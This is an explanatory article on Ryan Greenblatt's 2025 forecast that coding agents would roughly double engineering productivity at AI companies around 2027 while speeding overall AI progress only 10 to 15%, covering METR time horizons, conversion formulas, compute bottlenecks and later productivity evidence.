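# Ryan Greenblatt's forecast that AI will transform engineering in AI companies before AGI

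## The argument Greenblatt was answering, and what he predicted instead

*AIs will greatly change engineering in AI companies well before AGI* is a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI. He published it in September 2025 on Redwood's blog and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about the pace of AI takes place. The code for its small mathematical model, rgreenblatt's *AI progress rate ode* (2025), dates from 7 September.

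The forecast concerns coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision, and their effect on the companies that build them. Greenblatt wrote the piece to argue that such agents were unlikely to speed up AI progress by a large amount, and the "greatly" in its title refers to the change in engineering. He expected agents to make engineers at those companies about twice as productive around the start of 2027 or somewhat later, but AI progress as a whole to run only 10 to 15% faster at that stage. He expected AGI (artificial general intelligence), a term he uses loosely for AI that can do virtually all cognitive work, to arrive years later.

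### The case for very short timelines

A "timeline" in this debate is someone's estimate of when a milestone will arrive. The most important milestone is the full automation of AI R&D, which is the research and engineering that produces better algorithms and software for AI, and doesn't include buying more computing power. AI R&D is fully automated when AI can do all of it, so that removing the human researchers would hardly slow the work.

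Greenblatt was answering people who expect full automation within about three years. The strongest version of their argument starts from the claim that agents able to do a day's engineering work are little more than a year away. The engineers who build AI will benefit first, so the next generation of AI will come sooner. That generation will be better at engineering, so the one after it will also come sooner. On this view, no one has to explain in advance how AI will get from day-long tasks to month-long ones, because faster researchers will find a way.

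The date in the argument comes from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds a given share of the time, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is always the time a skilled person needs, even if the model finishes in minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour, more of the ten-minute tasks, and fewer of the day-long ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The 12-hour result came sooner than Greenblatt's trend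 line implied.

Greenblatt drew that line in August 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He put the doubling time of the horizon at around 135 days for 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He suspected that one unusually large step, OpenAI's o3 model, explained the faster pace, and settled on 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, the 50% horizon on METR's tasks reaches 16 hours about 1.3 years after the September post, around the start of 2027. (That is 2.8 doublings from a starting point of a little over two hours.) So Greenblatt accepted the first step of his opponents' argument, that agents of roughly the required ability were probably coming soon.

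The second step is the size of the benefit. Some participants in the same online debates expect at least a fivefold gain from agents that can do ten hours of an engineer's work, because they think such agents could take over 50 to 80% of the tasks. If those percentages are shares of the engineer's time, and the agent's share now takes none of the engineer's time while the rest takes as long as before, then 50% yields a factor of two and 80% a factor of five. Fivefold is therefore the top of the range, unless the engineer also gains a lot from work that would not have been worth doing without agents.

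In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, asked whether Greenblatt was responding to him, and added that he had already moved his own expectation from 2027 to 2029. Greenblatt replied that he mostly meant some employees of AI companies with shorter timelines than his own. He also admitted that disagreeing with somebody is a good way to prompt himself to explain his own views, and a decent hook for readers. He named no employees, but Anthropic had publicly stated a comparable view, expecting powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Later in 2025, Greenblatt addressed that prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He expected that it would clearly have proved false by the middle of 2027.

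### The 8-hour AI and the superhuman coder

Greenblatt defined an 8-hour AI as one that completes reasonably self-contained 8-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company about half the time, because "a day's engineering work" is too vague to forecast with. He also stipulated that the AI has no other relevant ability that is much stronger.

Greenblatt counts a task as taking less than 8 hours if 20% of the company's research engineers, chosen at random and given no more context than they already have from working there, would complete it successfully in that time. This is more demanding than it sounds, because the typical engineer might need two days for the same task or might not manage it at all.

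Greenblatt thought real work inside a company was probably harder for AI than benchmark tasks, and assumed that an 8-hour AI, one that could do 8 hours of real engineering, would have a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite. He called this assumption charitable to the other side, since a wider gap would push the 8-hour AI further into the future. He still saw a gap in the same direction in April 2026, when he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies were shorter than on METR's suite.

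One reader on Redwood Research's blog doubted that AI would stay limited to 8-hour tasks for long. If an AI can do any 8-hour task, the reader argued, a coordinating program could split a project of any length into 8-hour pieces and assign them, and the horizon for well-specified work would rise sharply. This is a serious objection because the whole forecast depends on a period when AI is good at a day's work but still poor at a month's. Greenblatt begins to answer it in his August post. He thinks the skills that let people do a day or a week of work are not enough for a project of several months, and he expects AI to acquire the more general skills later than people do. Those skills would include dividing a long project into self-contained pieces and noticing in week three that the division was wrong. It is much less clear whether this holds for software with a precise specification and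 good automatic tests, and the reader's claim was limited to well-specified tasks.

The superhuman coder, a milestone Greenblatt took from *AI 2027*, is well beyond the 8-hour AI. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines it as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. A superhuman coder leaves no coding for people to do, but they may still have to choose experiments and interpret results, so it falls short of fully automating AI R&D. AGI is broader than full automation of AI R&D because it includes work unrelated to AI, but Greenblatt did not expect a long gap between them. In 2026, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI that beats all humans on the job would probably follow within a year of fully automated AI R&D.

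### Three different speeds

Most of the disagreement turns on what exactly goes faster, and the word "speed-up" hides three quantities.

The narrowest is the speed-up of research engineering, the part of AI R&D that consists of building, running and optimising code, experiments and tools. Engineers with agents do not simply do their old work at a higher speed. They run more jobs in parallel and take on different ones. Greenblatt therefore measured the engineering speed-up as an equivalence: how many times faster the company's engineers would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. (In 2026 he applied the same measure to all of a company's technical work, engineering or not, and named it serial labor acceleration.)

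The next step is the speed-up of AI R&D, meaning how much faster algorithms and software improve. This is smaller than the speed-up of engineering, because engineering is only one kind of labour in research and labour is only one input. Experiments also need computing power, so a team that writes its experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for chips. Greenblatt did not treat this as a hard limit, because engineers can partly work around a shortage of chips by making experiments need less computing power.

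The broadest quantity is overall AI progress, the rate at which AI systems improve from all causes, including algorithms, training compute, and data. Writing code faster does not speed up a company's chip deliveries. Overall progress is easily confused with algorithmic progress because forecasters often quote the multiplier for algorithmic progress, which is larger. The multiplier in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, covers only algorithmic progress. Its value for the superhuman coder is 5, which Greenblatt converted to about 3.6 for overall progress.

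### What he predicted

Greenblatt's central guess was that 8-hour AIs would speed up engineering by about 2x once engineers had time to adapt, and he thought it would be hard to exceed 4x. He then applied a series of discounts for the inputs that agents do not speed up, which brought the speed-up in overall AI progress down to about 1.15x. At that rate, a year's worth of improvements would take about ten and a half months. His estimate for 1.3 years ahead was lower, at 1.1x, because he thought 8-hour AIs would arrive somewhat after that and companies would need time to adjust to them.

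Greenblatt still gave a 15% chance that 8-hour AIs would make overall progress more than twice as fast. Almost half of that, about 7 percentage points, came from routes other than AI doing the sort of work that human staff do. The main example is AI that produces large amounts of better training data for its successors. His central estimate covers only human-like labour, so someone could accept every number in it and still expect fast progress by one of the other routes.

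He also thought small speed-ups mattered. He estimated that the time until the superhuman coder arrives would be around 30% shorter because of the help AI gives before then, with a good part of that help coming near the end.

Greenblatt's more unusual prediction is that AI companies will spend a long time in a state that looks like automation from the inside but isn't, because engineering will change early while overall progress hardly does. He estimated "something like 1.5-4 years" of partly automated and greatly accelerated engineering before the full automation of AI R&D. He conceded that this is in some sense an obvious consequence of longer timelines and fairly continuous progress, but said he had not thought through what it would be like to live in such a period. The prediction also depends on extrapolations that he called uncertain.

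Greenblatt still expected the feedback loop to happen. He predicted that AI able to automate research engineering cheaply and at, say, 30 times human speed would make overall progress perhaps three times as fast, and that fully automating AI R&D would accelerate it massively. He and the company employees disagree about how capable AI must be before the loop takes hold. They think AI that can do a day's work is enough, while he thinks it must be able to do something close to the whole job.

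### Two companion posts

In the previous weeks, Greenblatt had addressed other reasons for expecting AGI very soon. In the August post, on Redwood Research's blog, he lowered his probability of full AI R&D automation by the start of 2029 to about 15%, from 25% at the beginning of the year, in response to OpenAI's release of GPT-5. Then, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he challenged the claim that better training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error, would soon make progress faster than its trend.

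His reply to that claim also suggests why people inside AI companies might hold shorter timelines than he does. He argued that a steady trend is made up of many hard-won advances, each of which looks to insiders as if it will break the trend. Progress would have slowed without these advances, so the next one is no reason to expect progress faster than the trend. He counted perhaps two real breaks in about twenty years, deep learning at scale and possibly large-scale generative pretraining. That rate, roughly one a decade, is high enough that very short timelines aren't absurd. He was equally doubtful that AI would soon build good training environments mostly by itself. He guessed that this would require at least a 24-hour time horizon at 80% reliability and might be about three years away.

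The August post also projects that the 80% horizon, doubling every 170 days, will reach month-long tasks about four years later, in 2029. Greenblatt's median from there was around two more years to the full automation of research engineering, even with AI helping, and then between three months and a year and a half to the full automation of AI R&D. Adding up these estimates is crude, but it gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits the 45% chance he gave to full automation by the start of 2033. Kokotajlo thought it about 35% likely that growth in the horizon would accelerate enough to make it double twice as fast on average as Greenblatt's trend before it reached a month, while Greenblatt said 10 or 15%. Kokotajlo also expected less time than Greenblatt did between month-long benchmark tasks and fully automated engineering.

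## How he got from faster engineers to faster AI progress

Greenblatt's estimate combines a date for the 8-hour AI, a guess at how much it helps engineers, and a formula that converts faster engineering into faster AI progress. He presents most of the numbers as guesses, and the result depends far more on some of them than on others.

### When the 8-hour AI arrives

Greenblatt started from GPT-5, the strongest model METR had measured at the time, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At his 170-day doubling time, that horizon reaches 16 hours after 1.3 years, and the 80% horizon grows from 25 minutes to around 3 hours. The AI in this forecast would therefore complete half of the 16-hour benchmark tasks but fail one in five of the 3-hour ones, so an engineer couldn't hand over a morning's work without checking the result.

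METR (2026) warns that a time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length to the AI. Some work has to be reliable and is hard to verify, and automating it may not be worthwhile until the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The human times in METR's tests also come from skilled professionals, and top engineers such as those at AI companies would be faster. This difference in speed may explain part of Greenblatt's factor of two between benchmark hours and company hours.

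The extrapolation is weakest at long horizons. Greenblatt had cautioned in his August post for Redwood Research that METR's suite might not measure horizons beyond about 8 hours well, and this calculation depends on measuring one of 16 hours. He had also expected horizons to be about 4 times as long on easily verified software tasks as on METR's suite, but in an April 2026 post for Redwood Research he put the gap at around 20 times. He took this as a sign that AI was becoming useful at a lower level of general ability than he had thought, and raised his estimate of that year's rate of progress.

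### Why 2x, with 4x as a ceiling

Greenblatt bases the 4x ceiling partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speed-up of the whole. An 8-hour AI would still need human help with some engineering tasks. Even if agents do everything else instantly, a 4x speed-up requires that those tasks take up no more than a quarter of an engineer's original time. If they take up exactly a quarter and agents do the rest ten times as fast, the speed-up is about 3.1x. Engineers also have to spend time explaining tasks to the agents and checking their work.

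On the other hand, AIs can work much faster than people, and engineers can shift towards the kinds of work that agents do well. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think this shift would make a huge difference at this level of capability, and he estimated about 2x once engineers had adapted. Later in 2025, he repeated the figure for early 2027 in a Redwood Research post on Anthropic's prediction.

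A commenter on the September post objected to Amdahl's law arguments in general and preferred Gustafson's law. Suppose an engineer spends half the day on work that agents can do ten times as fast. Amdahl's law assumes the total amount of work stays the same, so the engineer finishes it 1.8 times as fast. Gustafson's law assumes the engineer still spends half the day on the accelerated work and gets ten times as much of it done, which brings the day's total output to 5.5 times what it was.

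But much of the extra output is work nobody thought worth doing before. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) gives examples from colleagues, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between the tasks in a project. He considers the possibility that such code is worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. Greenblatt's speed-up measures usefulness, so it should fall between the speed-ups the two laws predict. The commenter agreed with Greenblatt about 8-hour AIs, and thought the distinction would matter once AI had fully automated a field.

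How much the human part of the work limits output is partly an empirical question. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace another and rises as replacement gets easier. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates it at 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. If the two mattered equally and review stayed fixed, even unlimited code would raise output by only about 26%. Kwa finds a higher elasticity between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. If coding took half of researchers' time and couldn't replace any of their other work, they would have no use for more than twice as much code, yet Anthropic reported an eightfold rise. Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5, assuming that the extra code is useful and that researchers divide their time sensibly. The two estimates concern different pairs of inputs, so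 both could be right. If so, review is the worse bottleneck, and better coding agents alone won't remove it.

Greenblatt's own check on the 2x guess was to draw a curve between two points. He assumed that AI was already making engineers 20% faster, and that it would make them 60 times faster at the superhuman coder, five years away at the current pace. With Y as years of progress, the curve is

1 + 0.2 · (60/0.2)^(Y/5)

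which comes to 1.9x at 1.3 years. He cautioned that the result is very sensitive to the 60x. At 1.3 years it isn't, particularly: doubling the 60 raises the answer only to about 2.1x. The starting point matters more. If AI was making engineers 10% faster in September 2025, the curve comes to 1.5x, and Greenblatt allowed some chance that AI was slowing them down.

### From engineering to overall progress

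Greenblatt regards engineering as most of the labour in AI R&D, partly because engineers build the tools that everybody else uses. He assumed that making engineering X times faster has the same effect as making all labour X^0.7 times faster. Labour is only one input to research, so he raised the result to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up in AI R&D. Under this formula, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, returns diminish as X grows, but the speed-up has no upper limit.

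The last discount is for everything outside AI R&D, which is mainly the growth of training compute. (Companies also spend more on data each year, but he left this out.) If AI R&D accounts for a share s of progress, the full formula is

overall speed-up = s · (X^0.7)^0.6 + (1 − s)

He took 65% as a generous value for s and 55% as his central guess. At 65%, a 2x engineering speed-up is equivalent to speeding up all labour by 1.6x, which speeds up AI R&D by 1.3x and overall progress by 1.2x. A 4x engineering speed-up is equivalent to 2.6x for all labour, which speeds up AI R&D by 1.8x and overall progress by 1.5x.

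He called these results somewhat charitable, and his central estimate for 8-hour AIs was 1.15x. Lowering s to 55% accounts for only a small part of the difference, bringing 1.22x down to 1.19x. The rest has to come from smaller exponents: multiplied together, they would need to be about 0.35 instead of 0.42. (His lower figure of 1.1x for 1.3 years ahead is a matter of timing.)

He tested the exponents on the superhuman coder and found that a 60x engineering speed-up yields about 5.5x for AI R&D, close to the 5x in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt expected only about 3.5x from engineering alone, and thought faster work of other kinds would bring the total closer to 5x. The exponents that fit his 3.5x, combined with his central 55%, would give about 1.13x for a 2x engineering speed-up, so the lower central estimate fits his other beliefs better than the charitable one.

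The 0.7 is open to dispute. Kwa assumes that coding takes half of a researcher's time, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Coding is narrower than research engineering, so the two figures don't conflict. But if 0.5 replaces 0.7 and everything else keeps its charitable value, a 2x engineering speed-up also gives a 1.15x overall speed-up.

Amdahl's law applies here too, because faster engineers may have to wait for the people who choose and interpret experiments. Suppose engineering is 70% of the labour and the other 30% is a strict bottleneck. If we keep Greenblatt's other charitable constants, the results compare as follows.

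| Engineering speed-up | Overall, Greenblatt's formula | Overall, other labour a strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.22x | 1.19x |
| 4x | 1.51x | 1.37x |
| 60x | 3.98x | 1.66x |

The choice of formula hardly matters when engineering is 2x faster, but at 60x it determines whether automated engineering is predicted to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Greenblatt recommended his formula only for moderate speed-ups, because a company that sped up only engineering would eventually run short of research scientists.

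*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this objection to much larger speed-ups. It argues that AI R&D includes many activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that the slow ones would hold back the rest. Greenblatt replied in the comments that this no longer applies once AI is better than the best human researchers at every part of the job, since no slow human part is left. The essay's author accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of how broad the milestones were. Greenblatt's reply doesn't apply to 8-hour AIs, which by definition leave a good deal for people to do.

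### The April 2026 version

Greenblatt published a simpler formula in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The speed of AI R&D is now

labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

where labour is the serial labor acceleration, covering all technical work, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. The exponents add up to one because he assumes that a company whose staff worked twice as fast, with twice the compute for experiments, would do research twice as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. With experiment compute unchanged, 4x labour makes AI R&D about 2.15x as fast and overall progress about 1.75x as fast. Doubling overall progress takes about 5.3x.

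The April model is only slightly more optimistic than the September one. In September, a 4x speed-up made progress only 1.5x faster, but the 4x in April applies to everything the technical staff do, including meetings and thinking. If the September formula is applied to all labour, a 4x speed-up makes progress between 1.7x and 1.85x faster, depending on s, and doubling progress takes a speed-up of between 4.7x and 5.6x. In a footnote to the April post, Greenblatt describes the speed-up modelling in an earlier post as out of date. If he meant the September post, the revision was small.

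His uncertainty about the exponents matters far more than the revision. He considered 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour and compute, and also the reverse. If labour gets the 0.7, a 3.7x acceleration is enough to double overall progress; if it gets the 0.3, doubling takes about 21x. By his reading, the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, requires around 8x. (Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula to arrive at 3.5x, but that is for doubling the speed of AI R&D alone.)

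### How hard a limit is compute?

A faster engineer still has to wait for experiments to run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains the strictest version of this objection, modelling algorithmic progress as depending on experiment compute alone. Under that assumption, coding agents add nothing to algorithmic progress, however good they are. The paper presents the assumption as a plausible approximation that keeps the model simple, and an appendix adds human labour back in.

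In models between that extreme and Greenblatt's formula, extra labour speeds up progress at first, but only up to a ceiling. Davidson tabulates these ceilings in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* When labour and compute are fairly poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67), no amount of labour can make software progress more than 4 times as fast. At about 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times, and at 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, there is no ceiling.

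Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the mix of the two that companies chose should show how well one replaces the other. The estimate was 2.58, which means they are good substitutes. But research on larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, which implies that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

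They had 27 observations and assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year, because the only ratio they had came from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Neither estimate deserves much weight. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones and may get better at it.

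Greenblatt defends his side with a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, he and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as a real one but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make far less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with many more and faster researchers to make far more. This is a good argument against the idea that labour hardly matters, but a weaker guide to how much it would help to speed labour up from here, since returns to labour could be high up to the present level and drop soon afterwards.

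A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that if compute and research labour were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long ago. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple model, but less so against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

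Most of the dispute over elasticity makes little difference for the 8-hour AI. A 2x engineering speed-up is equivalent to speeding up all labour by about 1.6x. If labour and compute have equal weight, that makes AI R&D 1.26x as fast at an elasticity of 0.67, 1.27x under Cobb-Douglas and 1.30x at 2.58. Only an elasticity close to zero changes the result much, and it lowers the figure towards 1.0x. That doesn't help the people Greenblatt was answering, whose case needs a much larger gain in engineering or a route to faster AI progress that avoids his formula.

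Some delays don't depend on the number of chips. Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out, and faster engineering doesn't directly shorten them. Companies may get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though nobody has direct evidence of how much it can be improved this way.

### Interpolating to the superhuman coder

Greenblatt's second method skips the 8-hour AI. He assumed that AI was already making overall progress 1.05x as fast in September 2025, and that the superhuman coder would make it 3.6x as fast. At the current pace, he put that milestone five years away. The curve joining these points is

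1 + 0.05 · (2.6/0.05)^(Y/5)

where Y again counts years of progress at the current pace. It reaches 1.14x after 1.3 years of progress and 1.24x after two.

However, faster progress means AI reaches later points on the curve sooner, so after two calendar years it will have made more than two ordinary years of progress. To account for this, Greenblatt set the rate at which Y grows, dY/dt, equal to the value of the curve. The speed-up then reaches 1.15x after 1.3 years and 1.30x after two. The superhuman coder arrives after about 3.5 years instead of five, but overall progress doesn't double in speed until about year three.

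The close match with his 1.15x is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods aren't fully independent. Greenblatt admitted this, explaining that the *AI 2027* estimate behind the 3.6x comes from reasoning similar to his conversion formula. The 1.05x also comes from that formula.

He also tried other endpoints, but starting from 1.2x or ending at 8x brings the superhuman coder forward by only about half a year. The result depends most on the five-year figure, which is close to what he and his opponents disagree about. The version with feedback reaches about 1.6x at 1.3 years if the superhuman coder is two and a half years away at the current pace, and about 2.6x if it is two years away. So this method yields a doubling by early 2027 only if one already assumes that the superhuman coder is little more than two years away.

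A feedback loop like this can speed up progress without sustaining itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with human labour and training compute held fixed. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that each extra point would have to raise productivity in AI R&D by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. Greenblatt's equation doesn't require a 15% gain, because its ordinary pace of progress already includes growing compute.

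### The route through training data

None of these calculations includes the training data that AI might produce for its successors. Gains from that data wouldn't enter through the labour term, so neither the 0.7 nor the 0.6 would reduce them. The *AI 2027* multiplier also excludes synthetic data. One of the scenario's authors confirmed this in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, but was unsure whether it was the right choice.

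This is the main reason that about 7 of the 15 percentage points Greenblatt assigns to a doubling of overall progress lie outside his model. The other 8 depend on his own numbers being wrong. Even with his charitable constants, a doubling requires engineering to go about 9 times as fast, which is more than twice his ceiling for 8-hour AIs. For that doubling to happen, either the ceiling must be far too low, AI must also speed up other research work, or labour must matter more than he thinks.

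Whether the data route works probably depends on the subject. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI R&D partly shares this advantage, since an agent can make a change and measure whether training improves. Progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. A loop that runs on checkable tasks could therefore make AI much better at research engineering while improving its other abilities less, and a single multiplier for overall progress would describe the result poorly.

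## How much faster engineers have become

Readers of the September post doubted the 2x figure, some as too high and others as too low. One called AI's real effect on software work "far more limited". Another imagined a program that splits any project into 8-hour pieces, and expected the limit on task length to disappear soon after the 8-hour AI appeared. A third thought work would shift to the best engineers, in which case an average across the whole staff would understate the change.

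AI has improved faster than Greenblatt expected on the benchmark he used to forecast when AI could do 8-hour tasks, while the progress of agents doing real work has been closer to his forecast. How much faster AI has made engineers is harder to measure, because many developers no longer want to work without it for a comparison.

### The benchmark ran ahead of schedule

Greenblatt's trend line put the 50% horizon on METR's tasks at 12 hours in October 2026 and 16 hours around the new year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, about eight months early. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April, appears to have reached about 17 hours that spring. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was also too cautious, predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much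 too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Engineers at an AI company also get its models before anyone else. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.6 before the end of 2025 and Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2026. If so, some of the engineers whose productivity Greenblatt was forecasting had agents with a 16-hour horizon at least nine months before the date in his forecast.

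The individual horizons are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite contains few tasks hard enough for it, and METR often had to guess how long the longest ones would take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers remains untested. If it did, it has underestimated how long those tasks are, and horizons have grown faster than the chart suggests.

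The doubling time is therefore the better test of Greenblatt's extrapolation, and it has shortened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 3.6 months, compared with the 170 days (about 5.6 months) he had settled on. At the new rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over fourfold at his.

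The same update includes tasks that require judgment, and AI did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is ordinary work at an AI company, so this is a gap in what agents can take over, although the work is closer to research than to engineering.

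### Agents on real tasks

Greenblatt's 8-hour AI has to succeed on tasks inside an AI company, and OpenAI has published the closest thing to a measurement of that. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded in its researchers' sessions and to estimate how long a person would have needed. In the latest results, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of the 4-to-8-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. For 2-to-4-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%.

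By this measure, OpenAI didn't quite have an 8-hour AI in October. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, agents will complete half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks around February 2027, and half of the full 8-hour ones somewhat later. That is close to when Greenblatt expected the 8-hour AI. The extrapolation is fragile because, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Greenblatt's definition is also probably stricter than OpenAI's bands, since it is based on the fastest fifth of engineers. On the other hand, the measure may understate what agents can do, because researchers don't limit their requests to self-contained tasks and some requests may be impossible.

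The benchmark result came early and the 8-hour AI arrived roughly on time, so the gap between them is wider than the factor of two that Greenblatt assumed. In October, OpenAI's agents reached 50% success on tasks of around two or three hours, months after the best horizon on METR's tasks had apparently passed 16 hours. The ratio is therefore at least five, so his assumption was indeed charitable to people with shorter timelines.

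The commentator Ramez Naam makes much more of the discrepancy in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares horizons at 80% reliability and finds that benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, he compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours with a figure for OpenAI that works out at about 12 minutes. But Naam converted the long horizons in these comparisons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR didn't measure them. The choice of 80% matters too. Success on OpenAI's tasks falls only from 46% to 35% between the shorter and longer bands, so something other than length must cause many of the failures. An agent that often fails on short tasks for such reasons will have a very short 80% horizon even if it regularly completes a day's work.

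Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running models and serving them to users. An engineer can safely leave an agent to watch a training run overnight, but somebody still needs to supervise it when it writes code for running and serving models, which is clearly research engineering.

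These numbers are also relevant to the coordinating program. Suppose it splits a project into ten pieces, and an agent has a 35% chance of completing each. The chance that all ten succeed on the first attempt is about one in 36,000. If an automatic test catches every failure, the program can retry the failed pieces, and with up to ten independent attempts at each, the whole project succeeds 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. Without such a test, the program can't identify which pieces to redo.

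The objection therefore held for software that is easy to check. Greenblatt granted much of this in April 2026, when he estimated a 20-fold gap between such tasks and METR's suite. But the objection was wrong about the rest of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

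OpenAI's usage figures are relevant to the reader's view that work would shift to the best engineers. In October the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Agent use is certainly concentrated among a few researchers, but the figures don't show whether they are the best engineers, and heavier use doesn't necessarily mean they get more done.

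### Trials with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR timed 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown no longer applies, because the agents of 2026 are far better. The misjudgment still matters, because most later evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity.

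METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, or speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no change, and the one for the returning developers extends to 38% less time, or a 1.6x speed-up.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, with good reason. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. The missing tasks are mostly those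 where AI helps most, and METR concludes that the true effect was probably larger than the measured one. The trial is at least hard to reconcile with the view that AI was still slowing such developers down at the end of 2025, but it doesn't show whether the gain was 1.2x or 2x.

### Four things "uplift" can mean

People in this debate call the productivity gain from AI "uplift", but use the word for at least four quantities. Suppose an engineer spends six hours of an eight-hour day on ordinary work that would have taken nine hours without AI. The engineer spends the other two hours on a dashboard that would have taken 15 hours without AI, but is only as useful as four hours of ordinary work.

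The speed-up is 3x on the tasks the engineer did, because 24 hours of work took eight, and 1.5x on the tasks the engineer would have done without AI. Measured by value, it is about 1.6x, because the engineer produced in eight hours what would otherwise have taken 13. This is the quantity Greenblatt forecast. The fourth measure, the number of engineers without AI needed to replace this one, should be somewhat higher than 1.6 because people who share a job lose time coordinating.

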